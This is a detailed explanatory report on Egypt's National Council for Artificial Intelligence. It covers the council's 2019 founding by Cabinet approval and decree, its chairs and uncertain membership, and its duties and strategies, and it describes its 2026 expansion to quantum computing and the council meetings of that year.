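# Egypt's National Council for Artificial Intelligence: founding, membership and mandate

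## How the council was founded in 2019

The Egyptian government's National Council for Artificial Intelligence (NCAI) draws up the country's strategy for artificial intelligence and oversees its execution. The Cabinet approved its creation in November 2019, and the minister of communications and information technology chairs it. In January 2026, the Cabinet widened the council's remit and renamed it the National Council for Artificial Intelligence, Quantum Computing, and Emerging Technologies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cabinet expanded National Council for Artificial Intelligence mandate to include quantum computing*.

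The Egyptian rights group AFTE, in *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt*, dates the government's institutional interest in AI from the council's launch. The International Science Council (2026), a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, also places the council's founding in 2019, two years before the country's first AI strategy. The founding took at least two steps, an approval by the Cabinet and then a decree. Only the Cabinet approval has a firm public date, and most short accounts give just the year.

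### Cabinet, ministry and decree

Egypt's President is head of state and head of the executive branch. The Cabinet, or Council of Ministers, works under him, and the constitution calls it "the government". In the Constitute Project's English text of the constitution, *Egypt 2014 (rev. 2019)* (2014), the government consists of the prime minister, who heads it and directs its work, and the ministers and their deputies. The government sets public policy together with the President, coordinates the ministries, and prepares draft laws and decrees. Each minister makes policy for one ministry within the limits of that public policy. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT, here the ICT ministry) is one of these ministries.

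A law has to go through parliament. The President, the Cabinet or any member of the House of Representatives may propose one. A committee of the House studies the Cabinet's bills and reports on them. The House then passes a bill by a majority of the members present, which must also be at least a third of all members. If the President objects within 30 days, the bill becomes law only if two thirds of the members approve it.

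A prime ministerial decree needs no vote in the House. Article 171 of the constitution lets the prime minister set up and organise "public utilities and interests" by issuing a regulation, provided that the government's ministers approve the text. In Egyptian administrative Arabic, the word translated literally here as "interests" can also mean a government department.

Decrees are quick to issue and cancel, so a body created by one can be abolished by another. In November 2018, Prime Minister Mostafa Madbouly set up a committee on human rights by Decree No. 2396, whose full text is online as the Supreme Standing Committee for Human Rights' *SSCHR Ministerial Decree* (2018). The decree also cancelled a prime minister's decree of 2015 and a justice minister's decree of 2003.

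A decree also carries less legal weight than a law. Article 95 of the constitution requires crimes and penalties to be based on a law, so a prime minister cannot create an AI offence by founding a council. The executive also cannot shield a decree from the courts, because Article 97 forbids exempting any administrative act from judicial oversight. When there is no sitting House, the President can issue decrees with the force of law, which lapse unless the next House approves them within 15 days of convening. No source suggests that he used this power for the AI council.

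### The work of the two ministries

Two ministries had already worked on AI strategy in 2019 by the time the Cabinet took up the National Council for Artificial Intelligence. According to the English text of Egypt's first national AI strategy, published in 2021, the council's technical committee, which drafted it, built on "previous work carried out in 2019" by the ICT ministry and the Ministry of Higher Education and Scientific Research. Independent experts and private companies also contributed.

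It is hard to tell how far the ministries had got. "Previous work" could mean a complete first draft or a folder of studies. The Arabic version, *الاستراتيجية الوطنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* (Egypt's National Council for Artificial Intelligence, 2021), is equally vague.

A review of Egypt by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries that sets standards for AI policy, offers some evidence of an early draft. The review (OECD, 2024) refers throughout to "the 2019 Egyptian National AI Strategy" and gives 2019 as its launch year, which would make sense if a version was in circulation by then. The published text cannot date from 2019, because it refers to that year's work as already past, counts new AI faculties up to 2020 and is written from the perspective of the technical committee of a council that did not exist until the last weeks of 2019. ESCWA's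 *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), an entry in the database of the UN's regional commission for Western Asia, dates the published strategy to January 2021, which fits its contents much better.

### Why the government wanted a national body

Sally Golestan Radwan, the ICT minister's adviser on AI, who led work on the strategy, has given the fullest account of official thinking in 2019. In an interview for Enterprise's *How the gov't plans to grow the AI sector* (2022), she described Egypt's AI industry before 2019 as "scattered". Most of its work was in video analytics and computer vision. Some banks and telecoms operators had begun to use data science to keep customers, score credit and assess risk.

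At that point, Radwan said, officials began to ask what Egypt wanted from AI. The people they consulted worried about lost jobs, the dominance of large corporations and threats to security, and some raised the possibility of machines that people could no longer control. The officials concluded that the country needed a national strategy for narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Radwan was describing, three years later, a policy she had helped to make, so her account is probably tidier than the discussions were.

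The strategy makes a mainly economic case. It cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI will contribute around 7.5% of Egypt's GDP by 2030, which put the country seventh in its region, behind the Gulf states. The strategy treats that figure as low for a country with Egypt's capabilities and makes raising it one of its main aims. It also reproduces a McKinsey chart of the obstacles organisations face in adopting AI, with the lack of a clear strategy listed first. The chart concerns organisations' own use of AI, so it only loosely supports a plan for a whole country.

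These are all reasons to have a strategy, but a ministry could have written one alone. The nearest thing to an argument for a separate national body is in the strategy's list of Egypt's weaknesses, which includes the lack of a specialised national body responsible for integrating or coordinating demand-driven AI research.

Egypt already had a good deal of AI activity to coordinate. The drafters counted hundreds of AI researchers at state institutions such as the National Research Center and the Agriculture Research Center, and about 60 companies developing AI applications. A state science fund had begun issuing calls for AI projects, and the ICT ministry ran its own centre for start-ups. Undergraduate enrolment in the public faculties of computers and information had roughly doubled, from 11,863 in 2013/14 to 24,093 in 2018/19.

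Other problems on the list crossed ministerial boundaries. Public databases were poorly integrated, and researchers could not access data that institutions had collected. Egyptian legislation did not cover the new questions AI raised about ethics, liability and biased data. One ministry would have struggled to fix these problems alone, which is a fair reason to put several ministers on one council.

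This list is an awkward explanation for the founding, though, because the council published it in 2021, more than a year after the Cabinet had approved a national body for AI. The passage may have been left over from the ministries' work in 2019, which would fit with student figures that stop at 2018/19. Or the drafters may not have thought of coordinating research as the council's job. Either way, the list is better evidence of what officials thought was wrong with Egyptian AI than of what ministers discussed when they approved the council.

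### The Cabinet meeting of 21 November 2019

Madbouly chaired a Cabinet meeting on Thursday, 21 November 2019. According to Egypt Today's *Cabinet approves establishing national artificial intelligence council* (2019), published that day, the ministers approved a "draft resolution" to establish a national council for artificial intelligence. English-language reports translate the Arabic word *qarar* as either "resolution" or "decree", so the draft resolution was most likely the text of a decree that the prime minister had not yet signed.

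According to the announcement, the ICT minister would chair the council, and other ministers and the heads of relevant bodies would sit on it. The council would outline a national AI strategy and oversee its implementation, keeping pace with developments abroad. It could cooperate with regional and international organisations and select AI applications that would help provide "safe, sustainable and smart services". Egypt Today named no members apart from the chair and mentioned no budget or date for a first meeting.

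The Cabinet gave the new council the task of outlining a strategy, so it did not treat whatever the two ministries had produced earlier in the year as a finished one.

At the same meeting, the Cabinet also authorised the ICT minister to sign agreements on the government's behalf with four American technology companies: Microsoft; ESRI, which makes mapping software; VMware, whose software lets one physical computer do the work of several; and Teradata, a data-analytics firm. The ministry was to pay for the agreements from its own funds over four financial years, from 2019/20 to 2022/23.

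No source connects the two decisions, although the same minister was involved in both and at least some of these products are useful for AI. Egypt Today reported the authorisation as a separate decision, and the next item in its report was a contract with an American firm for 50 new locomotives and the upgrading of 50 others. Cabinet agendas cover a mix of subjects, so an item's place on one is poor evidence of a link.

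### Decree No. 2889

The decree followed the Cabinet's approval. In *TMT 2025*, a guide to technology, media and telecoms law, lawyers at the Egyptian firm Shehata & Partners state that "Decree No 2889" established the council in November 2019 (Shehata, Kamel and colleagues, 2025). They don't give the day it was signed, an issue of the Official Gazette (the state's publication for laws and decrees), or who issued it. It is fairly safe to infer that the prime minister did, from Article 171 and from the way Madbouly had set up the human rights committee a year before.

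The Cabinet approved the draft decree on 21 November. If Shehata and colleagues are right to date the decree to November, it was signed within ten days, counting the day of the Cabinet meeting. They may instead have given the month of the Cabinet's approval for a decree signed somewhat later. The decree's number alone is not enough to determine which is correct.

Other accounts mention only the approval or do not address the difference. In the strategy's executive summary, the council wrote that the Cabinet "approved the formation" of the body in November 2019, but cited no decree. The OECD used almost the same words in its review. The OECD's database entry on the council, *National Council for AI*, lists only a start date of 2019.

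Digital Policy Alert's *Cabinet approved establishment of National Council for Artificial Intelligence*, which cites Egypt's State Information Service, dates the Cabinet meeting to 21 November 2019. It also lists the measure as "in force" from that day, but this is doubtful because the event it describes is the approval of a draft. The 2018 decree had its own date of issue, 14 November 2018, and its preamble says the prime minister acted "after the approval of the Cabinet". Under its last article, it took effect the day after its publication in the Official Gazette. If Decree No. 2889 followed the same pattern, the council came into legal existence some days or weeks after the Cabinet meeting.

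Searches for the decree's number in Arabic and English do not turn up its text online. What is publicly known of its contents comes from official summaries and press reports of the Cabinet's announcement, which leave out much of what such a decree can contain. Madbouly's human rights decree, for instance, required the committee to meet at least once a month and allowed it to consult outside experts, whose votes would not count. It also gave the chair authority over technical, financial and administrative decisions, placed the secretariat inside the foreign ministry and told the finance ministry to provide the money. Decree No. 2889 may answer all of the same questions for the AI council, or only some. The obvious place to check is the Official Gazette archive for the end of 2019, and a copy from there should also settle the date of signature.

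## Who chairs the council and who sits on it

Whoever is minister of communications and information technology chairs the council. The Cabinet's 2019 announcement, as Egypt Today reported it, assigned the chair to the office without naming a person. The governance section of the council's first *National AI Strategy* has the same rule. No source mentions a separate appointment, so a new minister presumably takes over the council along with the ministry.

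Two ministers have chaired the council so far. The first, Amr Talaat, was still ICT minister on 27 August 2025, when he proposed an Arab council of ministers for AI, according to allAfrica's *Egypt Proposes Arab AI Council to Strengthen Regional Cooperation* (2025). His successor, Raafat Hendy (spelled Hindi in some English-language reports), was chair by 12 March 2026, when The Egyptian Gazette's *Egypt advances AI strategy, digital governance* (2026) reported on a council meeting he led.

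The handover most likely came on 11 February 2026, when President Abdel-Fattah El-Sisi swore in 23 cabinet members (Ahram Online, *El-Sisi swears in 23 cabinet members in wide-ranging Egyptian gov't reshuffle*, 2026). If so, Talaat was still chair when the Cabinet widened the council's remit in January, and Hendy had been in the job for about a month when he led the March meeting.

### How officials describe the membership

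There seems to be no public list of members, only a series of short descriptions, most of them from the Egyptian government or based on what it told the OECD. The latest is an entry in the OECD's Policy Navigator, an online database of national AI policies. Egypt's contact point added the entry in February 2026, and an OECD analyst updated it the same day.

| Date | Source | Who belongs to the council |
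|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Cabinet announcement, in Egypt Today | The ICT minister, other ministers, heads of relevant bodies |
| 2021 | First strategy, executive summary | Representatives of all relevant government entities, independent experts |
| 2021 | First strategy, governance section | Government representatives, heads of relevant bodies, the private sector, independent experts |
| April 2023 | OECD database entry on the council | Government representatives, a technical secretariat |
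| 2024 | OECD review of Egypt | Government representatives, the private sector, independent experts |
| February 2026 | OECD Policy Navigator | Ministries, university experts, private companies |

One difference is the members' rank. The Cabinet referred to ministers and heads of bodies, who can commit their organisations immediately. A "representative" could be a minister or a mid-level official who must first get approval.

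The accounts differ more over members from outside government. Even the first strategy is inconsistent, since only its governance section includes the private sector. The sentence that does so repeats the phrase "heads of several bodies concerned" from Egypt Today's report of the 2019 announcement, so it seems to be the old wording with the outsiders added.

The council may have been meant to include people from outside government from the start, though. Digital Policy Alert, citing the State Information Service, describes the body that the Cabinet approved in 2019 as a partnership between government institutions, academics and practitioners from leading businesses. Egypt Today's report of the same meeting was only a few paragraphs long, so it could easily have left that out. But "partnership" is a loose word that could also describe a council of officials that consults professors.

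The 2023 database entry differs from the other sources. It looks like a questionnaire with fixed answers, so whoever filled it in may have picked the nearest options. Experts appear elsewhere in the entry as people the council works with "in close coordination", which suggests that they are not members.

The OECD wrote in its 2024 review that, besides the council's permanent members, "the Members invite external experts to attend meetings depending on the topic being discussed". This could reconcile most of the differing descriptions. If the permanent members are all officials and the external experts are guests, the 2023 entry covers only the permanent members, while the broader descriptions include everyone who attends meetings.

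Some later evidence supports this. When the council met again in September 2026, the Egyptian newspaper Al-Dostor's report *مصر تعتمد تقرير إنجازات الذكاء الاصطناعي للنصف الأول من 2026* (2026) listed "members of the council" and "a number of specialised experts" as separate groups of attendees. Madbouly's human rights decree has a similar rule for outside experts.

This is the most plausible reading, but the OECD did not write that all the permanent members are officials, and on the same page it described the council as including the private sector and independent experts. A few outsiders could hold permanent seats while others attend by invitation, or the membership could have changed between 2021 and 2023. The text of Decree No. 2889 would probably settle the question. The answer matters mainly for voting, because a company that advises the council on one topic has much less influence than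 one with a permanent vote on national AI policy.

### Which ministries take part

The public sources confirm a seat only for the ICT ministry. The evidence for other bodies is indirect. Some helped prepare the first strategy, and the OECD interviewed staff from others for its review, online during 2022 and on a visit to Egypt that November. Neither activity required a seat on the council.

| Body | Person named | Part in the work | Seat |
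|---|---|---|---|
| ICT ministry | Amr Talaat, then Raafat Hendy (ministers) | Chairs the council | Confirmed |
| Higher Education and Scientific Research | Maged Ghoneima (rank not given) | Joint work on strategy in 2019; OECD interview | Unconfirmed |
| Foreign Affairs | Essam Ashour (ambassador, deputy assistant minister) | Contributor to the first strategy | Unconfirmed |
| Planning and Economic Development | Mohamed Abdel Azim (general; post not given) | OECD interview | Unconfirmed |
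| Health | Tarek Saad (rank not given) | OECD interview | Unconfirmed |
| Agriculture | Mohamed El Qersh (rank not given) | OECD interview | Unconfirmed |
| Water Resources and Irrigation | Rania Abdel Hady (rank not given) | OECD interview | Unconfirmed |
| Trade and Industry | Nermine Abou El Atta (rank not given) | OECD interview | Unconfirmed |
| Justice | Omar El Mahdi (counsellor) | OECD interview | Unconfirmed |
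| Manpower | Khaled Radwan (rank not given) | OECD interview | Unconfirmed |
| CERT Egypt, the computer emergency team | Walid Zakaria (rank not given) | OECD interview | Unconfirmed |
| Small-business development agency (MSMEDA) | Four representatives | OECD interview | Unconfirmed |
| Suez Canal Economic Zone | Five representatives | OECD interview | Unconfirmed |

The higher education ministry has the best claim to a seat. It shared the work on strategy in 2019, and much of the first strategy depends on universities opening AI departments and adding AI courses. The foreign ministry is also a strong candidate. International activity is one of the strategy's four pillars, and a serving diplomat helped write the strategy.

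The interviews are weaker evidence of membership. The first phase of the strategy prioritised agriculture and water, healthcare, economic planning, manufacturing and Arabic language processing, and the OECD's list of ministries closely matches those sectors, so reviewers would have wanted to talk to these ministries whether or not they belonged to the council. A ministry's absence from the table is also weak evidence, because the OECD presented its interviewees as examples from a wider group. The defence, interior, finance and education ministries are all missing, but any of them could have a seat.

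### The technical committee and the authors of the first strategy

The technical committee that drafted the first strategy thanked the people who had helped in the executive summary, but did not give its own size, chair or members' names. The OECD's advice on updating the strategy, in its review, mentions a "Technical Committee of AI experts" alongside the council, so the OECD evidently thought in 2024 that the committee could still be consulted.

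The technical committee's later history is unclear. The executive summary of Egypt's second AI strategy, which covers 2025 to 2030, has almost the same paragraph of thanks, but the thanks now come from the council, with no mention of a technical committee. The committee may have lapsed, or an editor may just have changed the name.

The "technical secretariat" in the OECD's database is probably separate from the committee of experts. A committee of experts drafts and advises, while a secretariat usually prepares meetings and papers, and the database lists "AI policy analysts" as an example of the secretariat's staff. The ICT ministry's AI Unit is the most likely candidate. At the end of the first strategy, the council credited eight ministry employees with editorial support. Three came from the AI Unit: a manager of external relations, a researcher, and a translator who was also an administrator.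 The other five were publications, translation and design staff from the ministry's international relations division.

The same appendix has a list of twelve "main contributors", which is the best public evidence of who did the work. Four were officials:

- Talaat, as minister and chair of the council
- Khaled El Attar, deputy minister for administrative development, digital transformation and automation
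- Golestan Radwan, the minister's adviser on AI
- Essam Ashour of the foreign ministry

Six were academics. Amir Attiya was a professor of computer engineering at Cairo University, and Gamal Darwish had taught there and had headed the information section of the Higher Council of Universities. Ibrahim Moawad worked at Ain Shams University and directed an AI programme at Galala University. Samhaa El Beltagy was at New Giza University, Nagla Rizk at the American University in Cairo and Mohamed Zahran at New York University. The other two came from business: Islam Zekry, chief data scientist at Commercial International Bank, and Ahmed Abaza of the AI company Synapse Analytics.

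This list cannot be taken as the council's membership, because the Cabinet had announced a council with several ministers and Talaat is the only full minister among the twelve. He is also the only one whose entry mentions a position on the council. The list may be closer to the technical committee, since many of the people on it are specialists, but the appendix does not identify anyone as a member of that either. The word "main" implies that other people also contributed.

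Still, half of the twelve main contributors listed were academics, one of whom worked abroad, so the strategy was not purely the work of civil servants. Some of the twelve also stayed close to AI policy afterwards, and the OECD interviewed five of them (Radwan, El Beltagy, Rizk, Zekry and Abaza) in 2022. The OECD may have picked them from the strategy's appendix, or the ICT ministry, which supported the review, may have suggested them. Either way, a fairly small circle of experts seems to have provided much of the input to both the strategy and the review.

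The first strategy also called for a "dedicated track" on AI ethics inside the council to advise the government, identify ethical problems and write guidelines for developers. The strategy did not specify who would staff the track, or whether ethicists and lawyers would join the engineers who dominate the contributor list.

### How the council chooses its experts

The official descriptions do not give the number of places for independent experts, their term of office, how they are selected or any rule on pay. The only real clue is the OECD's remark about invitations, which implies that the members choose the experts and may invite them for just one meeting. But the experts who worked on the national strategy must have had a longer commitment, because drafting one takes months.

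These documents also contain no rule on conflicts of interest. The first strategy recommends giving most government AI projects to Egyptian companies, or to international ones with an office in Egypt, as long as their quality and cost are competitive. People from companies that build or use AI helped to write it. An advisory body would normally want its experts to declare their interests in this situation. Nothing suggests that anyone behaved improperly, and a plan for an AI industry would be worse without that industry's advice.

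The government may hold better information than it has released. The first strategy's indicators include the number of committees formed each quarter and the "profile of contributors (individuals and entities)" on them. If the ICT ministry collected this data, it would know which outsiders took part and how often.

### Whether the membership changed in 2026

The Egyptian Gazette described the council's March 2026 meeting as its first "under its new mandate". The phrase most obviously refers to the wider remit that the Cabinet approved in January, but it may be a loose translation. Arabic news reports often use the word *tashkil*, or "formation", for the membership of a committee or cabinet. If the original announcement used the phrase "new formation", it was referring to new members.

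Some details don't fit the first explanation well. The Gazette still called the body the National Council for Artificial Intelligence in March, two months after the Cabinet had approved the longer name. Digital Policy Alert's *National Council for Artificial Intelligence, Quantum Computing and Emerging Technologies* lists the January change as "under deliberation" rather than in force. Most of the decisions the Gazette reported were about AI and data, and none were about quantum computing. By September, Al-Dostor was using the new name and the council was discussing a quantum strategy.

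None of this is strong evidence that the council's members changed. Newspapers are often slow to adopt a long official name, and a policy database can be out of date. The wider mandate is still the better explanation, because the January decision is on record and no source reports a decision to replace the members.

Some of the council's members had probably changed anyway. If other ministers sit on it because of their jobs, as the ICT minister does, the February reshuffle would have replaced some of them automatically. The number depends on which ministries have seats. Ahram Online reported, for example, that Khaled Abdel-Ghaffar stayed on as health minister, while Ashraf Salem Zaher became the new defence minister.

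## What the council is charged with and what it has decided

The National Council for Artificial Intelligence gives the fullest public list of its duties in the governance chapter of its first strategy. The chapter lists eight duties, and the verbs used to describe them show how far the council can act alone.

| Duty in the first strategy | The council's part |
|---|---|
| The national AI strategy | Draws up |
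| A mechanism for following up the strategy's implementation | Draws up |
| National priorities for AI applications | Identifies |
| Applications that offer smart, safe and sustainable services | Identifies |
| Regional and international cooperation on AI | Reviews |
| International protocols and agreements on AI | Reviews |
| Policies and plans for the technical, legal and economic framework of AI | Recommends |
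| Programmes for training and for supporting the AI industry | Recommends |

The council has the most freedom over the strategy. On paper, it can write the strategy, choose priorities and check progress on its own. It can review international agreements on AI, but its listed powers do not include deciding whether Egypt signs them. It can only make recommendations on laws, economic policy and training programmes.

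The sentence that introduces the list puts the council in charge of "outlining, implementing and governing" the strategy, although none of the eight duties involves running a project. The executive summary fits the list better, as it has the council overseeing implementation, setting and tracking performance indicators, and making adjustments where needed.

The strategy also describes how Egypt would choose AI applications. Committees of business experts, academics, researchers and likely users would score ideas from one to five for feasibility, importance and urgency, ideally every six months. Feasibility would depend partly on whether data, skilled staff and money were available. One test of importance was whether a project would raise Egypt's position in international AI rankings. The best ideas would go to a trial stage, and a committee of experts would see the results before any wider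 launch. The strategy does not specify whether these committees would belong to the council, so the council's role could range from scoring ideas to approving a finished list.

The OECD's database entry lists only seven duties. It omits the review of regional and international cooperation, and its version of the training duty does not mention support for the AI industry. These omissions seem more likely to come from careless copying or an older text than from a narrower mandate. Middle East AI News' *Egypt adds quantum computing to AI council mandate* restated the duties in 2026 and included cooperation, but described the council as "promoting" it. Promoting cooperation involves seeking partners, whereas reviewing it may mean only commenting on other people's agreements. The article is a weak basis for choosing between the two wordings because it dates the first launch of the national strategy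 to 2018, before the council existed.

### No known power to license, inspect or fine

None of the eight duties lets the council license an AI system, inspect a company or fine anyone, and no source reports that it has such powers. The OECD's database classes it as a "coordination or advisory council / committee" and lists among its functions monitoring how the government implements AI policy.

The text of Decree No. 2889 could contain more than the official summaries do, though it would be strange for every summary to leave out a power to fine companies. The council's own plans also suggest that it lacks this power. Under the first strategy, its ethics track would "communicate and coordinate" with the appropriate government bodies when Egypt needed new laws or regulations, so those bodies would make the binding rules.

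The council's second strategy, from January 2025, also suggests that the council did not yet consider itself a regulator. *Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research* (Farahat, 2026) quotes one of the strategy's aims, which is to create "a nucleus for a clear regulatory body". The council may hope to become that nucleus, but the quoted passage does not name a candidate.

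The council can still have a lot of influence without these powers, because the ministers who sit on it can carry out its recommendations in their own ministries.

Farahat, a lawyer who was the lead expert for UNESCO's report on Egypt's readiness for AI, also writes that the council established a personal data protection centre in 2025. This is probably a mistake. Egypt's Personal Data Protection Law, which parliament passed in 2020, provides for the centre as a public authority under the ICT minister, though the council may have encouraged the government to get it running. The two bodies are easy to confuse because the same minister chairs the council. The law allows the centre to license organisations that handle personal data, so anyone who thought the council had created the centre could conclude that the council has regulatory powers of its own.

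### Strategies, charter and data policy up to 2025

The council's first major output was the 2021 strategy, whose first phase ran from 2020 to the end of 2022. The Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI, which the council had planned two years earlier as a task for its ethics track, followed in April 2023.

The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the charter as five principles: human-centred design, transparency, justice, accountability and security. Thirteen general guidelines apply to everyone involved with AI. Another 16 cover technical matters for organisations that develop, deploy or manage AI systems.

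The charter seems less binding than Farahat's phrase "ethical and regulatory framework" suggests. Morrison Foerster lists it under "Principles, Studies, & Recommendations", and the OECD describes it as a guide in its Policy Navigator. The first strategy had separate indicators for publishing guidelines on responsible AI and for having "a set of rules and regulations". The charter meets the indicator for guidelines but probably not the one for rules and regulations.

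The second strategy came out in January 2025. According to the Policy Navigator, its targets for 2030 are 30,000 AI experts, more than 250 start-ups and an ICT sector that contributes 7.7% of GDP. It also calls for a national foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

In September 2025, the council published an open data policy, which Farahat describes as Egypt's first comprehensive national framework for opening non-sensitive government data. The policy includes licensing rules and plans for a central data portal. It addresses the lack of access to public data, which the first strategy had listed as a weakness.

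### The wider remit of January 2026

The Cabinet widened the council's remit on Wednesday, 14 January 2026. Daily News Egypt's *Egypt’s cabinet approves state land disposal rules, expands AI council mandate* reports that ministers approved the council's new name and a scope that includes biotechnology and quantum computing. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers. The new name does not mention biotechnology. The article does not define "emerging technologies", so the limits of the mandate are unclear.

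The Cabinet gave several reasons. It wanted Egypt to follow international trends in digital governance, which it thought should extend well beyond AI. It also wanted regulatory and ethical frameworks for more technologies, to support start-ups and make Egypt more competitive internationally.

These reasons are very general, and none identifies anything the council couldn't do while its remit was limited to AI. A more practical explanation is that the government wanted a quantum strategy and needed a body to take charge of it. The council was considering such a strategy by September, which fits this explanation, but no report of the January meeting mentions a plan for one.

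The council could already recommend legal policies for AI, so drafting "regulatory frameworks" for quantum computing would only extend that work to another technology. Middle East AI News reported the wider scope alongside the council's old duties and mentioned no new enforcement powers.

The decision attracted little attention. The Egyptian Gazette's *Cabinet approves statutes for law on disposition of state-owned property* (2026) confirms the date of the meeting but covers only the rules on state land.

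In 2019 a decree followed the Cabinet's approval, so an amending decree would be expected in 2026, but a brief search found none published. Digital Policy Alert still listed the change as "under deliberation" months later. Officials nonetheless treat the change as complete. Hoda Baraka, an adviser to the ICT minister on technology skills, said in September that the council's role had expanded to include quantum computing and emerging technologies, according to Al-Dostor.

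The prime minister may have signed a decree that is hard to find, as the original one is. Otherwise, the council may be relying on the Cabinet's approval alone. This makes little practical difference while the council only reviews and recommends. It would matter more if the council tried to impose rules on a biotechnology company, which could then challenge the council's authority in court.

### What the council approved in March 2026

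The council held its first meeting under the new mandate on Wednesday, 11 March 2026. The Egyptian Gazette reported four decisions:

- approval of the executive plan for the second strategy, with 56 sub-indicators for measuring progress
- activation of the open data policy
- formation of a temporary joint committee to improve access to data
- approval of a national governance work plan for 2026, which included guidelines on the safe use of AI applications aimed at children

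The executive plan came roughly 14 months after the launch of a strategy that runs for only six years. The first strategy had included the details of its opening phase in the same document. Ministries may well have been working from a draft of the new plan during 2025, but until March the council had no approved sub-indicators for judging the work, at least none mentioned in the Gazette.

The report does not list the 56 sub-indicators. They presumably break the strategy's main targets into smaller ones, such as how many people finish a training course in a given year. It's hard to judge a monitoring system without seeing its indicators, because one that counts courses is much easier to satisfy than one that measures whether the graduates find work in AI.

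"Activation" of the open data policy is also vague. The council had published the policy six months earlier, so the word most likely means that government bodies were to start applying it. The temporary committee makes sense as part of this, because opening data requires cooperation from the institutions that hold it. The Gazette did not report who was on the committee, how long it would last, or whether it could order an unwilling institution to release a dataset.

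Hendy also announced at the meeting that Egypt was starting an AI training programme with UNESCO for Egyptian government institutions and for partners in Arab and African countries. He said Egypt had applied for observer status on CDNET, an international steering committee for new digital technologies. The Gazette presented both as the minister's announcements rather than council decisions.

### The national governance framework

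On 14 March, three days after the meeting, the council released a guide to Egypt's National AI Governance Framework, according to Digital Policy Alert. It released national guidelines for trustworthy and responsible AI the same day. The Egyptian Center for Responsible Artificial Intelligence prepared both documents and now seems to be doing much of the work that the council had planned to give to its internal ethics track. The Gazette's report of the meeting mentions neither document, so it is unclear whether the members formally approved them there.

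The framework is a set of documents that includes the national strategy, the guide, the guidelines and later guidance for particular fields. Middle East AI News' *Egypt publishes AI governance framework & GenAI guidelines* describes the four tiers into which the guide sorts AI systems. The red tier prohibits systems that pose an unacceptable risk to Egypt's sovereignty or to fundamental rights. High-risk systems, such as those in critical infrastructure and biometrics, are orange and must pass checks before deployment and remain under oversight afterwards. Chatbots and deepfakes are yellow, and their makers must disclose and label the use of AI. Ordinary low-risk software is green and comes under a voluntary code.

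Under the framework, the council is the "central policy hub", and other bodies handle the mandatory check before deployment. The ICT ministry carries out the policy, the Software Engineering Competence Centre checks technical conformity, and regulators in each sector handle compliance in their own fields. The mandatory check is still the best evidence for thinking of the council as a regulator, because it is close to a licence.

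It is also doubtful whether the framework can prohibit anything by itself. Middle East AI News expects enforcement measures to follow, because the framework draws on existing Egyptian laws, but names no penalty for breaking the new rules. If an existing law bans a practice, the ban applies with or without a red label. Otherwise, "mandatory" and "prohibited" probably describe rules Egypt intends to adopt, especially as the government wants experience with the framework to inform a future AI law.

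In the same month, the council published national guidelines on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The guidelines cover risks such as misinformation, invented answers, bias and loss of privacy, and include extra advice for education, public information and synthetic media.

### What the council adopted and discussed in September 2026

The council met again in September 2026. Al-Dostor reported on the meeting on Thursday, 24 September, and the next day published a report in which Baraka, speaking to the television channel Extra News, said it took place "last week". The council had a long agenda but adopted only one of the main documents before it.

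| Document | Al-Dostor's report of the meeting | Baraka's description |
|---|---|---|
| Progress report for January to June 2026 | Adopted | The meeting covered it |
| Quantum computing strategy, 2027–2030 | Reviewed in outline | Not mentioned |
| Guide to government purchases of AI | Discussed | In preparation |
| Policy on generative AI in government | Discussed | One of the measures discussed |
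| Charter on responsible AI for children | Reviewed | Work continuing on a child protection policy |

The main results in the progress report on the second strategy included an educational app called Sia, an AI assistant for the courts and more than 40 AI applications in government and banking. Al-Dostor listed these as achievements of the first half of 2026. Baraka also gave a figure of more than 40, but for the applications that state bodies have now. The number may therefore be a running total that includes older systems, in which case fewer applications were added in those six months than Al-Dostor's list suggests.

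The newspaper's summary of the results does not give scores for the 56 sub-indicators that the council had approved in March. The council is also judging the progress of a strategy it wrote, and its chair runs the ministry that built some of the products shown at the meeting, which included Karnak, a large language model, and Bel-Masry, a platform that transcribes speech, translates text and reads it aloud. An outside evaluation would be more convincing, but the OECD's database recorded in 2023 that nobody had evaluated the council, and no later evaluation seems to be public.

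The quantum strategy is the clearest sign so far that the council's wider remit has changed its work. The outline covers training and research, access to infrastructure, applications useful to Egypt, and preparation for the risks of quantum technologies. The council reviewed the outline but did not adopt it, according to Al-Dostor, and the strategy is not due to begin until 2027. Biotechnology, the other named addition to the remit, does not appear in the accounts of either meeting.

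The policy on generative AI covers the government's own use of these tools, so it is narrower than the national guidelines published in March. It follows presidential instructions that the council also discussed. Baraka said the policy would stop officials from entering government documents and data into public AI tools. This is a sensible place to start, because an official who pastes a confidential file into a public chatbot sends it outside the government's control.

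The purchasing guide would set conditions for buying AI systems from Egyptian and foreign companies. The first strategy had suggested that companies seeking to supply government AI projects first compete on a sample of non-sensitive data and then submit written proposals, which officials would assess with help from academics. The reports do not show whether the new guide keeps this method.

The charter for children follows from the governance plan that the council approved in March. It covers harmful content, exploitation, bias and invasions of privacy, and it encourages uses of AI that help children learn and create. Al-Dostor called it a national framework, but it may not have been in force yet. Baraka said that work on a child protection policy, which may be the charter or a closely related document, was still under way with the National Council for Childhood and Motherhood and the national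 telecoms regulator.

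## How the council stands to the ministry, the Cabinet and the President

Public accounts differ on which body the National Council for Artificial Intelligence answers to. In 2019, Egypt Today reported that the council "follows the Cabinet". The phrase is probably a literal translation of the Arabic verb *yatba'*, which officials use when one body comes under another. The OECD's 2023 database entry lists the council as reporting to a ministry, and Shehata and colleagues, who are lawyers, wrote in 2025 that it "operates under" the ICT ministry.

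If the council belongs to the ministry, the ICT minister can direct its work alone, but other ministers may treat its plans as requests from a colleague who has no authority over them. If it belongs to the Cabinet, it answers to the prime minister, who can press any ministry to cooperate.

### What the founding decree provides

In *المجلس الوطني للذكاء الاصطناعي في مصر*, a legal commentary on the council's founding decree, No. 2889, Maged Hashem Kilani writes that the council comes under the presidency of the Council of Ministers, meaning the prime minister's office. Article 5 of the decree requires the council to report its results and recommendations every six months to the prime minister and then to the President.

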